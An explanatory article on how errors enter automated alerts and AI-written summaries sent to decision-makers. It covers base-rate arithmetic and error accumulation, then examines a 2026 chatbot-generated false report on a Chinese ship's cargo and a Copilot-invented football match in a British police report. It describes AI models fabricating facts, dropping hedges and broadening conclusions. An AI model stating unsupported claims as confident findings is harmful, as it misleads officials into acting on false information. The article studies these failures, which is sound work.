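# Errors in automated alerts and AI summaries that reach decision-makers

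## How reports reach decision-makers through automated steps, and where errors enter

Governments, police forces, hospitals and armed forces use software to watch for events that need a response. When one seems to have happened, the software raises an alert, either alone or with human help. Increasingly, these organizations also use software to write the summaries that go to decision-makers, the people with authority to act on a report, such as ministers or duty commanders. Decision-makers usually see the report but not the material behind it. Errors in these systems predate AI that writes text. The known cases range from false missile warnings in 1979 to a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026.

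An alert can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert for an event that did not occur or was not of the reported kind. A miss is a real event for which no alert went out. Summaries can contain other kinds of error. A fabrication is a statement in an AI output that the source material does not support (many researchers call this a "hallucination"). An omission is a fact in the source that the reader needed but the summary left out. A distortion is a fact that the summary includes but with its meaning, certainty or severity changed, as when "possible leak" becomes "leak".

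### From raw data to the reader

If a fuel depot near a border catches fire, information about the fire passes through roughly six steps before a minister reads it, and software can do some or all of the work at each step.

| Step | What the software does | Errors it can add | Example in the depot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers sensor readings, images, calls and posts | Miss, false alarm | Cloud covers the depot, so no satellite image shows the fire |
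| Detection | Compares the data with a pattern or threshold and flags matches | False alarm, miss | The software flags steam from a nearby cooling tower as a second fire |
| Ranking | Scores the alerts and puts them in order | Miss, distortion of severity | The fire lands at place 140 in a queue, and analysts have time for 50 |
| Summarising | Condenses the file into a few sentences | Omission, distortion, fabrication | "Two callers think they heard a blast" becomes "an explosion occurred" |
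| Formatting | Puts the text into a template with a title, a map and a severity colour | Fabrication, distortion | The casualty field is empty, and the software enters a zero |
| Distribution | Selects the recipients and sends the report | Miss, false alarm | The officer on duty for that region is not on the list |

On December 4, 2025, errors in both collection and detection led ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake early warning system, to announce a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. According to the USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the processing centre misread signals from five seismometers as one large event. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. Phones then received the alert through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, an app and their own operating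 systems.

Ranking software sets the order in which people look at things. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page says its Maven software locates objects in the images and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. If such a system scores a real event as normal, analysts are likely to miss it, even though it is in the data. Grading an event's severity too low does similar damage. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre of Turkey's first large earthquake of 2023 could have had Google's highest-level alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, but the system sent only 469 of these alerts. Half a million people got a lower-level alert meant for light shaking, which is much less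 prominent on the phone.

Formatting is mostly harmless when the template is fixed, but it can introduce errors when a generative model draws the template. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* that in January 2026 the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted a wind forecast map for part of Idaho showing two towns that don't exist, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that the errors came from generative AI.

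On January 9, 2025, two days after deadly wildfires had swept Los Angeles County, an error in distribution sent a warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire across the whole county of 10 million people. Officials used Genasys software, whose algorithm, according to CBS News, uses population density, hazard areas and escape routes to map who gets a message. Insurance Journal (2025), reporting on a congressional inquiry, said officials had coded the area correctly but the coding for the precise location failed to save. The warning also gave no specific location, so recipients could not tell that it was not meant for them. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025), which ran the inquiry, blamed software failures, vague wording and a lack of federal standards. The county's correction, *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), added a human error by calling the message an evacuation "order"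 in one sentence and a "warning" shortly afterwards, although in California an order tells people to leave now and a warning tells them to get ready.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Anyone who wants to know how good an alert system is needs at least four quantities:

- precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts
- recall = true alerts ÷ all real events (medicine calls this sensitivity)
- base rate = real events ÷ all items the system examines
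- false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all items that are not real events

Precision is the one that matters to a person holding an alert, since it is the chance that the alert is correct. It follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system examines 10,000 items a day, of which 10 are real incidents. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 1%. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alerts (95% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so its precision is 9.5 ÷ 109.4, or about 9%. Its maker could still truthfully advertise "99% accuracy", because the system classifies 99% of all items correctly, even though about ten in eleven of its alerts are false. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were real incidents, the same software would raise an average of 950 true alerts and 90 false ones, and its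 precision would be 91%.

The best-known version of this arithmetic is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the threshold is set to catch 80% of spies, 8 spies fail the test along with 1,598 loyal employees. With a threshold set to limit false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail and over 99.5% of all employees are classified correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The committee found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per true detection far more than either the threshold or the test's accuracy. The exact numbers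 depend on a simplified statistical model that the committee said not to take literally, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any test of similar accuracy.

Raising the threshold, so that a system needs more evidence before it alerts, can reduce false alerts but can also make the system miss true targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that flag a person who matches some number of suspicious attributes. In this model, recall stays near its maximum until the threshold exceeds the number of attributes that a true target would typically match, then falls exponentially. Precision approaches 100% at very high thresholds, but by then the system flags almost nobody.

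So a system often needs to accept low precision to catch rare events at all, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Doctors can accept it in screening because a positive result usually leads to a second, better test. The committee noted that the polygraph had no such second test, and advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only to trigger further investigation. Investigation takes staff, and Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI text in *From Tokens to Semantics*, noting that false alarms use up limited human-review capacity. If checking an alert takes ten minutes, the system in the example above creates about 18 hours of checking a day to find nine or ten incidents.

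Nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the committee thought that in screening it could only be estimated within rough bounds. Precision measured in one city or hospital is therefore a weak guide to precision in another, so somebody has to measure it where the system is in use.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose four automated steps keep a single fact in the depot report, such as the operator's name, intact with probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99. If the failures are independent, the fact survives all four steps with probability 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.89. If the report has ten facts that each run the same risk independently, all ten arrive intact only about a third of the time.

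Multiplying the steps' success rates shows how likely a fact is to survive every step only if each rate is the chance that a step keeps the fact given that the earlier steps kept it. Rates measured by testing each step separately on clean input may differ from these, so the true chance can be higher or lower than their product.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026), an independent researcher, tested how well facts survive a chain of AI steps. He wrote briefs of twelve invented facts and passed each brief through six steps, each of which saw only the previous message and had to reissue it in full. He compared five formats, from free prose to rigid data structures. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. In the worst format, almost all of the 2.7-point loss occurred at the first step, and the losses then stopped. Had each step independently lost that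 share, about 85% of the facts would have survived. With a small, weak model, 61% to 82% survived, depending on the format.

Zeng's conditions were favourable, however, because each step only had to copy the content. He argues that the collapses other researchers report occur where each step transforms it. In one study he cites, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) likewise found gradual distortion when language models repeatedly translated a text back and forth. Summarising an incident file also transforms the content, so accuracy is likely to be lower than the strong model's 97.3%.

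Zeng also planted errors by replacing the name of a responsible person with another plausible name after the third step with the weak model. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Later steps could not restore the right name because the message no longer contained it. The same is ordinarily true in a reporting chain, so adding later steps does not protect against an earlier error.

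Failures also coincide because they share a cause. In FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, a USGS scientist says ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it raises an alert. Four simultaneous false readings would be very unlikely if the sensors failed independently. In the Nevada case, one communications fault between Reno and the processing centres caused false readings at three of the five stations, one short of the four-sensor minimum. A broken seismometer and local noise caused the other two.

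Getting the same answer from an AI model several times is also weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the same model produced every repetition. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, typically sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Among the questions that drew a fabricated answer, the share with all samples in one group ranged from 39% for a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts. The grouping relied on a similarity score, which may have treated answers that differed only in a name or a figure as the same, so the 99% could be somewhat inflated.

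### Why the last reader is badly placed to notice

Reports can easily lose expressions of doubt on their way to decision-makers. When a caller says "I think it was, like, maybe a bang," a summary is likely to cut the words that express uncertainty. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that AI compression tended to remove conversational hedges from transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos on medicine. Formal hedges increased, but not enough to make up for the loss, and the effect varied with how the researchers set up the input. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews findings that models also express little doubt of their own, including a 2023 study in which they stated 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were.

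AI summaries can also drop limits on scope. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. It counted a conclusion as broadened if, for example, a result about a stated number of patients became a claim about patients in general, or a finding became a recommendation. Three of the ten models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Prompts that asked for accuracy led to more broadened conclusions than plain requests for a summary. The researchers ran their latest tests in March 2025, so the percentages are old, and they tested summaries of scientific texts, not incident reports.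 But the same error can easily occur in a summary of an incident report. If "two of nine witnesses saw smoke" becomes "witnesses saw smoke", a minister reading the summary cannot tell that there were seven other witnesses.

Readers also cannot detect these errors from a report's appearance. The Idaho map looked like any other forecast at first glance. In Zeng's experiment, the weak model lost a good part of the facts but broke the rules of its most rigid format only about 1% of the time, so a program that checked only the layout would have passed nearly all of that output. Official markings such as a crest or a reference number do not show whether an analyst or a model wrote the text.

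Errors also enter through repetition, when several reports restate one source and seem to corroborate each other. The classic example involved no automation. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), on American intelligence before the Iraq war, concluded that the president's daily briefings overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, through attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data. The briefings left "an impression of many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources (passage reproduced by The American Presidency Project). Suppose five reports each have a one in five chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If all five restate one source, it is still one in five. Software that can turn one message into five differently worded reports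 in a few seconds makes this mistake easier to make.

### Checks and disclosures

In human review, a person checks an alert or summary before anyone passes it on or acts on it. Earthquake warnings leave no time for this review. ShakeAlert staff are on watch around the clock, but in December 2025 they examined the data and withdrew an alert only after it had reached phones. Even when there is time, review is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

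A provenance label shows readers that AI produced or shaped a text and, ideally, which sources it used. In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency's fully automated products, which go to readers as senior as the president, now carry a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. Most readers of official summaries don't get this much information. However, the agency did not publish the template, and Whitworth did not give an error rate when he described it.

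To know how often a system errs, a reader needs an error statement, which is a published account of the system's error rate that includes what was counted, over what sample and by whom. False alarms are fairly easy to count because each one leaves an alert to check. Counting misses requires a separate record of what happened, and counting fabrications and omissions requires someone to check the summary against its source. Who does the counting also matters. Google told the BBC that the system "performed well" before it acknowledged the failure in Turkey.

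## The false report on a Chinese ship's cargo, 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on September 18 in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relied on unnamed sources.

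### What CNN's sources said

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the episode began with intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) from the Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave this intelligence to a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from classified government databases, and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

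CNN had four sources on the plan to intercept the ship, but not all of them confirmed every other detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's sentence attributing the plan to all four. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the detail about boarding to two of them and the detail about aircraft to the other two. 444.hu's Hungarian account, *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával, miután hamis hírszerzési jelentést generált* (2026), cites a single source for the aircraft.

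| Claim | Unnamed sources behind it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One or two others (retellings differ) |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One, in most retellings |
| AI tools had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

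CNN's four sources are better evidence than one would be, but nobody outside CNN can tell whether they saw the events themselves or heard about them from the same colleague. It is also unclear what the aircraft were doing. A surveillance plane watching the ship would be much less significant than helicopters carrying a boarding party.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. The chatbot's answer was false either way, but it would be easier to understand if the crates held vacuum pumps, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to enrich uranium, than if they held furniture, in which case the answer had no basis.

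CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Pentagon also has agreements, announced on May 1, with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to put their technology on classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The analyst could have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that nobody has shown this.

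### What other outlets changed

Many outlets retold CNN's story in the following days, and several altered it without citing any evidence of their own, some by making the events more severe. In TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the components became "nuclear arms on board" and the boarding became a near "invasion". The New Republic's version opens with "World War III". Engadget ran Campbell's (2026) *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* under a summary stating that the US "nearly attacked" the ship. CNN's sources described a plan to intercept and board it, although boarding a ship could lead to shooting.

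Other changes concern who did what and are harder to spot because they sound like ordinary detail. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst discovered the use of AI, but in CNN's account the analyst was the one who used it. The Indian Express credited the discovery to "more experienced analysts", while other accounts mention only officials. Ynetnews attributed the boarding detail to all four sources, which doubles its apparent support.

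AI summaries contain the same kinds of distortion and fabrication, but there is no sign that AI caused them here. Even if someone read about the ship in ten places, all ten accounts would rest on one investigation by two reporters. Hindustan Times qualified its account with "if true", and that qualification is still appropriate.

### The chatbot's answer

Intelligence analysts routinely combine sources. An analyst might infer what a crate contains from a vague line on a manifest and an intercepted call about the buyer. A colleague can judge that inference if the analyst records the source of each fact. A chatbot can merge the same material into a single fluent conclusion without recording the sources, so the reader has to reconstruct the reasoning before checking it.

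Accounts differ on how the material got into the chatbot. Hindustan Times, whose wording is close to CNN's, reports that the chatbot combined open-source material with signals intelligence "in government holdings", which suggests that it could search those databases. The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it both. If the chatbot retrieved the intercepts itself, the analyst may never have read the ones it relied on. An analyst who supplied them could have compared them with the answer.

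The public facts fit several kinds of error, although press accounts call the mistake a hallucination. The chatbot may have invented an item that was in none of its sources. It may have dropped a qualification and described equipment that could be used in a weapons programme as equipment for one. Or it may have wrongly linked true facts about two companies with similar names. A reviewer who compared each statement with its source would probably catch an invented item or a missing qualification. If the chatbot confused two companies, however, every statement might have a genuine source and only the link between them would be wrong, so the reviewer would have to redo the analysis to find the error.

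The base rate matters here too, since very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If one ship in 2,000 carries them, and a chatbot wrongly reports them on one in every 200 ships that don't, it will raise about ten false alerts for every true one, even if it never misses a real case. Nobody has published the real numbers, and a ship that analysts already suspect is more likely to carry such parts than a random one.

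### The standard report format

The error began in a chatbot's answer to an analyst's question. Anyone who saw the answer in that form would have known it came from a chatbot, and most people know that chatbots can be wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite the finding as a standard intelligence report. Officials trust this kind of document, as Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* notes in its Romanian version of CNN's text. The new format gave readers more reason to believe the conclusion, although the evidence about the cargo was no stronger.

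Their belief was reasonable, because reports in a standard format usually come from a trained person who has weighed the sources. Officers who receive dozens of reports cannot repeat the analysis behind each one, so they rely on the format as a rough sign that the analysis was done. This worked while writing a convincing report required much of the knowledge needed to get its contents right. A language model can produce a report in the same format without doing the analysis, which makes the format much weaker evidence that anyone has weighed the sources.

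Reformatting can also remove warning signs. It cuts the analyst's question, along with any hint that it was leading, and the conversational style that identifies a chatbot. A model rewriting the answer as a finding could also drop a "may" or a "possibly". CNN's account does not include the text of either version, so it is unknown whether this report lost any hedges. However, the officials who looked more closely had to discover that AI had helped to write it, so if the report carried a label, readers evidently did not notice it.

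The border that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts on its fully automated products might not have helped either, because a human analyst chose the question, accepted the answer and sent out the report. The analyst's involvement would have made the report look like human work, even if the analyst had not checked the answer.

Officers would have trusted the false finding just as much if the analyst had typed it into the same template by hand, so the reformatting does not deserve all the blame. But typing it would have taken longer, and someone who has to fill in a field for sources or confidence may notice that there is nothing solid to put there. The model that did the formatting was unlikely to detect this. If it received only the finding and not the manifest, it had nothing to check the finding against, like the later steps in Zeng's experiment that kept passing on a planted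 wrong name.

This use of AI is also easier to regard as harmless. Automated formatting probably saves time at little risk for a weekly summary of work done, but the risk is much higher when the content is an unverified claim that could lead to the use of force. The New Republic quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise that GenAI.mil would let staff "format documents" at unprecedented speed. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* reports that in July 2026 a Pentagon task force in Hawaii built more than 20 AI agents for sailors and helped automate operational reporting and the preparation of briefings. Nothing connects that project with the ship.

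### How officials caught the error

Officials caught the error because they went back to the underlying intelligence before the boarding. The public accounts do not explain why they did so. The check might have been routine before any armed operation, or one officer might have found the claim odd. TechRadar notes that there is no information on what verification took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

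The order of the discoveries is also unclear. If someone checked the cargo because they had learned that AI wrote the report, a prominent label on the first page might have prompted the same check weeks or hours earlier. If someone first found the error by comparing the report with the manifest, and only later asked how it had happened, a label would have added little. These two versions support quite different reforms, and an inquiry could establish which is correct by interviewing a handful of people.

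It is tempting to conclude that the system worked, since nobody boarded the ship. But to know how well such checks work, one needs the catch rate:

catch rate = false reports caught before anyone acts ÷ all false reports that would otherwise lead to action

The false report about the ship's cargo was caught, but nobody has published the total number of such reports, so the catch rate is unknown. It would be 100% if this was the only one, but 10% if nine others led to action. Even if this case had been chosen at random, it would show very little, because a check that catches only one false report in twenty would still have had a 5% chance of catching it.

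Reporters heard about the ship because aircraft were flying and the other country was China, so the case can't show how common such errors are. A chatbot's mistake that a supervisor quickly deletes does not make the news. A false report that leads to extra surveillance of an innocent company may never come to light, because nobody has a reason to reopen the file. One of CNN's sources said that this was not an isolated incident, but retellings of the story give no number from that source. Estimating the rate would require checking a random sample of AI-assisted reports, including those that caused no trouble, against their sources.

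Before the last check, neither the analyst nor anyone else who handled the report caught the error, even as the report circulated and the military drew up plans. Relying on the last check is also a bad idea, because by then people have spent hours or days preparing, and an officer who wants to stop has to argue against an operation already under way.

### Verification standards and pressure for speed

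Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, under different orders and safety standards, with no single set of standards for verifying the tools' output. Outlook India and several other outlets reported this in nearly the same terms. Uneven rules matter here because reports travel between commands. An officer in the Middle East who receives a report based on intelligence from Hawaii may assume that its author followed the checks required in the officer's own unit.

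Cohen, one of the two CNN reporters, also described on air "some consternation" inside the Pentagon about missing guidance from Hegseth, and "no consistency across the branches", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. One of his sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. The ship incident illustrates the problem well, because the analyst was in the loop from the beginning, which would have satisfied a rule that merely required a human there.

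Some veteran intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, also told CNN that the technology pushes analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster, which leaves more room for mistakes. Several sources added that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning. That is an impression, and senior people have often complained about the habits of junior ones, so experiments on automation bias are a better guide to who over-trusts machines. The complaint about speed is more credible because it matches the department's stated policy. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give about three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at all classification levels, and he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five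 months.

The argument for speed is that a military that decides slowly may lose to one that decides quickly, and officials told CNN that the US must not fall behind China. One source told CNN that AI also "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The argument for speed is serious when a missile is on its way, but weaker for a cargo ship, which takes days to cross an ocean. Officials found time to look more closely before the boarding, so someone could probably have done the same before the report went out.

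In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, written for the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants China and the United States to set up mechanisms that keep technical failures from becoming security crises. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. This is good advice, but the chatbot had already drawn on multiple sources, so a second source helps only if someone reads it independently of the chatbot.

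### The Pentagon's response and calls for an inquiry

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirms nor denies the episode, and it does not explain how the department verifies intelligence or how often that verification fails.

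Within two days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for immediate investigations by the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) adds that they wanted the watchdogs to have unrestricted access to any similar cases not yet public. That access could help show how common such errors are.

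Although Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, the letter does not confirm the failures. The senators cited "a public report" and wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. They also wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Demanding a measured error rate would be more useful, because no method of producing intelligence, with or without AI, eliminates errors.

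The letter mentions the ship alongside a US strike in February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed well over a hundred people, many of them children. The senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. The evidence that AI was at fault is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame humans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that the central failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. The strike is therefore weak evidence that chatbots often invent targets, and better evidence that a correct warning can exist somewhere in the military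 without reaching the people who decide.

The ship came up in Congress again when two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited the near-interception as an example of AI misuse that "could have easily precipitated a war with China". They asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on topics including any past incidents in which AI chatbots had raised concerns.

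## The invented football match in a British police report, 2025–2026

On November 6, 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel at Villa Park in Birmingham. Birmingham City Council had banned Maccabi's supporters from the match on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, which acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police, as the Home Secretary told the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such groups bring together councils, event organisers and other bodies to advise on public safety. To support the ban, the police gave the group a written report that listed a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United on November 9, 2023. The two clubs never played that match. The false entry came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, although the chief constable twice told Parliament that AI was not involved.

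This case, unlike the story of the Chinese ship, has a detailed public record because an inspectorate and a parliamentary committee questioned the people involved and published much of what they found.

### How the match got into the report

British police plan large events under a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who turns it into tactics, and bronze commanders, who carry it out. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, traced the error through this structure in a letter to the Commons Home Affairs Committee dated January 15. On September 5, 2025, the force's intelligence manager asked Copilot about Maccabi's last match in the UK and emailed the result, an invented match, to the silver commander. The silver plan included the match, and the intelligence manager repeated it at the first gold meeting on September 17. It then went into the report for the Safety Advisory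 Group, dated October 23. By then it had circulated inside the force for 48 days, evidently without anyone checking it.

The police could easily have checked whether the match took place. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee on December 1 that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match and won 1-0, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He also said that Maccabi had played in England against Chelsea and Stoke City, and that the police there would have reports on how the fans behaved. He had attended the Chelsea match, along with about 3,000 Maccabi supporters. The report therefore cited an invented match in place of real ones that would have given the force useful information.

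| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the result to the silver commander |
| September 17 | The gold meeting hears about the invented match |
| October 16 | The Safety Advisory Group advises that Maccabi fans should get no tickets |
| October 24 | The group meets again to reconsider, with the written report |
| November 23 | The Sunday Times questions the report's claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam |
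| December 1 | Lord Mann tells MPs that the match never happened; Guildford blames "social media scraping" |
| January 6, 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the error came from a Google search |
| January 9 | Guildford learns that the intelligence manager used Copilot |
| January 12 | Guildford writes to the committee and names Copilot |
| January 14 | The committee publishes his letter, and the inspectorate publishes its preliminary findings |

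The silver commander wrote the report with approval from the most senior level of the force. The Safety Advisory Group was going to rely on it for what the group's chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Someone then leaked the report to the press, and one officer told inspectors that the force had also taken its main media messages from it.

### The other inaccuracies

Most of the report's errors concerned Amsterdam, where violence broke out around Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, compared the report with Dutch official documents and interviewed Dutch commanders. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies, including the invented West Ham match.

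| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot search |
| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed over several days | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 | None known |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Possible |
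| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Possible |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Unknown |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver | Possible |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Possible |
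| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Unknown |

Cooke's letter mentions AI only in connection with West Ham. Five weeks later, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reported confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. The committee didn't specify which claims, but it said that senior officers had repeated the false information to MPs, and its footnote cites an exchange about the four claims marked "possible" in the table. At least one of the four probably came from Copilot, but nobody outside the inquiries can tell how many did.

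The false claim about the river could have come from a misunderstanding on a video call, from Copilot or from both. Guildford told MPs that, on a call with one of his chief inspectors on October 1, Dutch commanders had described people being thrown into the river. But the Dutch police told inspectors that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector took notes by hand, typed them into an email on October 9 and threw the originals away. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said. Without the original notes, or a public record of when the officer or a colleague queried Copilot about Amsterdam, the call and Copilot's output cannot be checked against each other.

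People can make such errors without AI. Guildford said the figure of 5,000 officers was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many officers the operation would have needed over several days. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with a match in Paris. Lord Mann suspected that the figure of 500–600 fans came from adding about 400 Israelis trapped in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70 who had caused trouble. If he is right, people who were in danger were counted among the attackers.

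### How much the invented match mattered

Guildford told MPs that the West Ham error had "no material impact" on the report. He had a good case, because the Safety Advisory Group advised the ban on October 16, eight days before it considered the report, and Cooke found that the police briefing at that meeting did not contain the false match. The report's sentence about the match also contained no claim of disorder. A visit to London two years earlier without any recorded trouble would have been a mild argument for letting Maccabi fans come to Birmingham.

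Cooke still took the errors in the report seriously for two reasons. The commanders would have had them in mind when they decided to recommend a ban, and the group needed accurate information when it reconsidered the matter on October 24. Both reasons apply to the West Ham match, which the commanders had known about since September, but much more strongly to the claims about Amsterdam. The force had originally planned to host Maccabi's supporters and changed its mind because of its conversation with the Dutch police. The ban would very probably have gone ahead without the West Ham sentence, but an accurate account of Amsterdam would have made the case for it considerably weaker.

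The match is better evidence of how the force checked its information. When Paul Kohler, a member of the committee, asked why nobody had contacted London's Metropolitan Police about the supposed fixture, Guildford replied that the information was irrelevant. But a recent visit by the same supporters to another English city should have been among the most relevant facts in the report, and one phone call to ask about it would have revealed that it never took place.

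Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment. His list supports this, because all seven inaccuracies other than the West Ham match make the disorder or the supporters look worse. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going this way would be 1 in 128. That figure is only a rough guide, because Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies and several may share a source. Still, carelessness alone would normally produce some errors in the supporters' favour.

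The Home Affairs Committee went further and concluded that the force had selected evidence partially "in order to justify the ban". It also criticised the force for playing down high-confidence intelligence, received in early September, that some local people were being urged to "arm themselves" before the match. The force's evidence to the Safety Advisory Group focused heavily on the danger from Maccabi supporters. Playing down the intelligence may have mattered more than any of the fabrications, because a threat against visiting fans is a reason to consider protecting them, for example by bringing them in on escorted coaches.

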